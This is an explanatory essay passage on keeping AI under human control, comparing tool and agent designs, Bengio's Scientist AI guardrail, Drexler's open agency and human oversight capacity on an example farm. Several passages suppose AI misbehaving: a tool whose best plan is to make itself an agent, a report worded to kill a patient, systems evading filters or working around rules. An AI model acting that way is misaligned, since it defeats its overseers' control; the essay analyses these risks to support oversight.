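A predictor may not have enough data to determine why the seedlings are dying. Someone then has to choose an experiment, which looks like a way for goals to return. The 2025 paper proposes a separate network that suggests experiments and is more likely to suggest the more informative ones. Suppose that cold and a fungus are equally likely causes. Heating a tray of seedlings would save it nine times in ten if the cause is cold, and one time in ten if it is the fungus. On average, the result would remove about 0.53 of the 1 bit of uncertainty about the cause, while painting the tray would remove none, so the network would be more likely to suggest heating.

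The network has a goal in a weak sense, because it ranks actions by their predicted results. But it doesn't favour either explanation, it considers one experiment at a time, and people decide whether to carry out its suggestions. Those suggestions could still be dangerous, since infecting the whole greenhouse with the fungus might be more informative than heating one tray. The paper therefore proposes that Scientist AI screen them for harm. If an automated laboratory carried out every suggestion and fed back the results, the combined system would be an agent with the lasting aim of gaining knowledge.

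The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that intelligent systems benefit from making choices at every level, including which parts of an input to focus on, how long to compute, which examples to learn from and which experiments to run. For example, suppose a farm wants to find the temperature below which seedlings die, to within 0.01 °C in a range of about 10 degrees. Testing random temperatures would take on the order of a thousand trays. If each tray instead tests the middle of the remaining range, ten are enough, because each result halves the range and 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

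This is good evidence that very capable AI will make many choices about what to learn, but much weaker evidence that it will have internal goals. The rule of testing the midpoint determines every experiment, but it doesn't encode any preference about whether the seedlings live. Gwern counts almost any selection of actions as a form of agency, whereas step 5 of the cybernetic argument requires a lasting goal.

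The 2026 paper discusses a similar objection, that competitive AI must run experiments, seek information and use tools. In its design, separate code supplies any agency that a task requires, and the predictor can block the actions that this code proposes. People can therefore see and replace the goal, but the safety theorem covers the predictor and not the code. Little code is needed to supply agency. As the 2025 paper points out, a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve a goal and having a program carry out the answers.

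Bengio launched the organization LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to develop this kind of AI, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). In November 2026 the article described the system as still under construction. Recent accounts emphasize using it alongside agents more than replacing them with it. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) presents it as a way to watch, judge and block models that organizations already run. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the predictor a supervisory role in a larger system, where an agent might propose a software patch and the predictor would forecast the consequences.

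### Advice instead of action

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed building AI as a tool, as a simpler way to keep it safe. He observed that most software works out which action would score best on some measure and then shows the result to a person. Google Maps, for example, compares routes and displays the best one, which the driver is free to ignore. An agent would do the same calculation and then carry out the action itself. Karnofsky argued that programmers can nearly always separate the calculation from the action, so even a very general AI could run as a tool.

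On the farm, the system would list three ways to get boxes by Friday, with the cost and risks of each, and the owner would place the order. This approach relies on the system not choosing its words for their effect on her. *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, a discussion of Karnofsky's proposal, describes a medical system that "cures" a disease by giving the patient such a terrifying report that he dies. A defender of tools replied that a tool would work out the answer separately from how to present it. But he admitted that the more precisely he defined a tool, the less confident he was that nearly all powerful AI would fit the definition.

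Stuart Armstrong raised a different problem in *Tools want to become agents*. Suppose someone asks an AI tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they have. One of those resources is the tool itself, which may be more effective than all the others. For many goals, the best plan would therefore be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This might not be explicit in the plan. It could be a side effect of a complicated plan, or the plan could lead people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

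A commenter objected that a tool told to do something "and stop" wouldn't create an agent that carries on. Armstrong replied that a tool could suggest a plan and stop, and the plan could still be to turn the tool into an agent. This is correct, but his argument shows only that such a plan could be the tool's top suggestion. It doesn't show that the tool would try to get anyone to accept the plan, despite his title's claim that tools "want" to become agents. Armstrong himself called the argument "somewhat weaker" than an earlier one about another type of AI, and said the real question was how far his toy example applied to real systems.

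The owner can also ask for a plan that she and her staff can carry out by hand. The remaining danger is that she approves a plan without understanding its effects, which becomes more likely as she has more plans to read.

### A thousand decisions an hour

Ashby's law applies to overseers as well as machines. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and lists requisite variety as one of four requirements for control. Variety, in this account, includes how often someone can intervene as well as how much power they have. An owner who can stop any pump on the farm still lacks control if she always learns of problems an hour too late.

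Suppose the farm system makes 1,000 distinct decisions an hour, of which about five are harmful, and the owner has time to review ten. If she picks the ten at random, she will find a harmful one about once every 20 hours.

The law shows why more careful review won't solve this. If each decision has an independent 0.5% chance of being harmful, the uncertainty about which ones are harmful is about 45 bits an hour. Ten yes-or-no rulings on randomly chosen decisions provide at most 10 bits, so at least 35 bits of uncertainty remain, however good the owner's judgement is. This impossibility result applies only to oversight in which the owner rules on individual decisions without help in choosing which ones to look at.

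One solution is *filtering*. Suppose another program flags 80% of the harmful decisions and 0.6% of the harmless ones. The owner then gets about ten flags an hour, and she can stop the four decisions that are harmful. If the program instead flags 5% of the harmless decisions, she gets about 54 flags an hour, and the ten she can review include fewer than one harmful decision on average. Most of the regulation now depends on the filter, so it has to be accurate. It would have to be better still if the farm system were trying to get around it, and the 2025 Scientist AI paper requires a guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it guards.

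The owner can also set *coarse constraints*, such as no payments above €500, no new chemicals and no contracts longer than a month. A single rule can cover all 1,000 decisions without anyone reviewing them. Such rules will sometimes block a good purchase, and they can miss harm that builds up in small amounts. For example, forty contracts at €400 each would stay within the payment limit but commit the farm to €16,000.

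*Default refusals* block any decision that nobody has approved. If the owner applied this rule to everything, it would stop almost every harmful decision but also about 985 harmless ones an hour, and the farm would stop running. The rule works better when applied only to actions that people can't undo. If eight of the 1,000 decisions are irreversible, such as signing a contract or releasing wasps, she can review all eight and correct the others later if necessary.

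An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, which argues that AI is a "normal technology" that people can control, recommends a similar mixture. It argues that if a person must approve every action, usually either that person will start approving actions without checking them or the system will lose out to a less safe one. It instead recommends monitoring systems, shutting them down automatically when they cross a safety threshold, giving them access only to the resources a task needs, and having them refer uncertain or risky decisions to a person.

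These measures let people give up control of details while keeping control of the aims. Chin and colleagues likewise argue that losing control at a lower level doesn't necessarily mean losing it at a higher one. The owner can decide whether the farm grows tomatoes or basil without setting each valve, but she needs reliable information about how the farm is doing and a way to change its goals.

The Knight essay's optimism depends on its forecast that AI won't be much more capable than people who use AI. In chess, as the essay acknowledges, a person working with a program can hardly do better than defer to the program. Gwern describes how this happened in competitions where people teamed up with programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, the players mainly chose between moves suggested by several programs. By about 2007, human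 mistakes, including wrong clicks, increasingly decided games. If the same happened on a farm, the owner could still decide what to grow, but her corrections to the details would do more harm than good.

### Bounded tasks and divided roles

In the open agency model, a later version of his proposal for AI services, Drexler assigns the stages of a large project to different systems:

- Several models receive the goal as a prompt and propose plans.
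- Other models criticize the plans and help people choose one.
- Separate agents carry out small parts of the plan, each with a budget and a deadline.
- Independent monitors check the results, and people revise the plan if necessary.

To solve the box shortage, three models might each suggest a solution, two others might check prices and delivery dates, and a purchasing program might receive €600 and a Thursday deadline. None of them needs a goal that lasts beyond its own job. The models can still be very capable, because the work is divided by role rather than ability.

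The arrangement needs more coordination than a single agent does, though Drexler thinks big projects need separate planning, management and auditing anyway. He accepts that a single agent may be more efficient for narrow, fast tasks such as driving.

For the checks to work, the critics must make different mistakes. If each of three critics independently misses a dangerous plan 10% of the time, only one dangerous plan in a thousand gets past all three. If they are copies of the same model with the same blind spot, one in ten gets through. Drexler therefore asks for diverse and independent checks, but these will be hard to achieve if developers build most systems from the same few models.

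The open agency model also cannot stop other people from building agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* argues that if people can build aligned general AI, they can probably use the same methods to build misaligned agents, whether or not the parts are tools. It adds that nearly every approach to alignment faces this danger, so it is a weak reason to reject this one. Drexler is also concerned about dangerous agents, and says that preventing them may require a degree of human coordination that is hard to achieve.

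In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct that would limit how far each of its own models should go to complete a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. Models must accept being shut down, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

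This addresses Soares's worry that a system good at removing obstacles will treat its owner as another obstacle. If a box supplier's website doesn't allow automated orders, a farm system that followed the code would look for another supplier or report failure. It could be as resourceful as the rules allowed, but some orders would go unfilled.

A model trained to follow this ranking may instead learn to follow what its grader rewards, as the experiments on reward-seeking suggest. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training at the time of publication. It plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well the code works.

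### The competition argument

Gwern's main claim is that tool AIs could disappear because people prefer agents, even if no theorem rules tools out. He calls the use of tools a "highly unstable equilibrium", and his first reason is speed.

As AI gets faster, its users gain a larger speedup from leaving people out. Suppose the farm system takes ten minutes to find a supplier and the owner takes another ten to approve the order. Letting the system order by itself would halve the total time. If a later system finds suppliers 100 times as fast, the search takes 0.1 minutes, and the whole process takes 10.1 minutes with the owner's approval. Removing the approval step would then make the process about 100 times as fast.

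Gwern's second reason is that agents learn better because they can choose their own data and experiments. He also gives what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always choose to only give advice, so the best agent can do whatever the best tool can. Gwern notes that this holds only if the agent has learned when not to act. The proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, so it may have little bearing on the systems that people actually train. It also doesn't show that tools are impossible, or even much worse.

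The comparison also depends on who pays for accidents. Suppose an agent earns the farm €120 a day more than a tool would, but causes €20,000 of damage to neighbouring farms once every 100 days on average, or €200 a day. If the neighbours bear the cost, the owner is €120 a day better off with the agent. If she is liable, she is €80 a day worse off and will choose the tool.

The Knight essay makes this kind of reply to the competition argument. It says that companies in industries from steamboats to meatpacking often raced to cut safety because they could make others pay for accidents, and that regulation ended those races by making the companies pay. It also points to self-driving cars, where Waymo, which had a strong safety culture, pulled ahead of Cruise, in large part because Cruise lost its licence.

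The essay explicitly leaves out military AI, the source of some of Gwern's best examples. He describes how the US Air Force struggled to find enough people to oversee its drones, and how the Pentagon moved towards autonomous weapons despite promising to keep people in the loop. Neither side in a war can sue the other for damages, so liability gives them no reason to prefer tool-like AI.

Unlike Gwern, Drexler argued in 2019 that tools for narrow domains would win out economically despite the advantages of agency. So far, the largest AI companies have bet on agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says they are doing so because it makes business sense and their users want it. It also argues that developers can't make AI docile just by wanting to, because training AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven. Experiments could test this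 claim about training, and if it is true, the effect would be a problem for tools even without competition.

Liability will also do less to encourage the use of tools as agents become more reliable. If the farm's agent caused the same damage once every 250 days instead of every 100, the cost would fall to €80 a day, and the owner would choose the agent even if she had to pay. That may be a good outcome for ordinary accidents. But liability can't make a company pay more than it is worth, so a very small chance of a catastrophe would hardly affect its choice between a tool and an agent. Aguirre's proposed caps on computing power would apply before any harm occurred, so they would not depend on the company's ability to pay.
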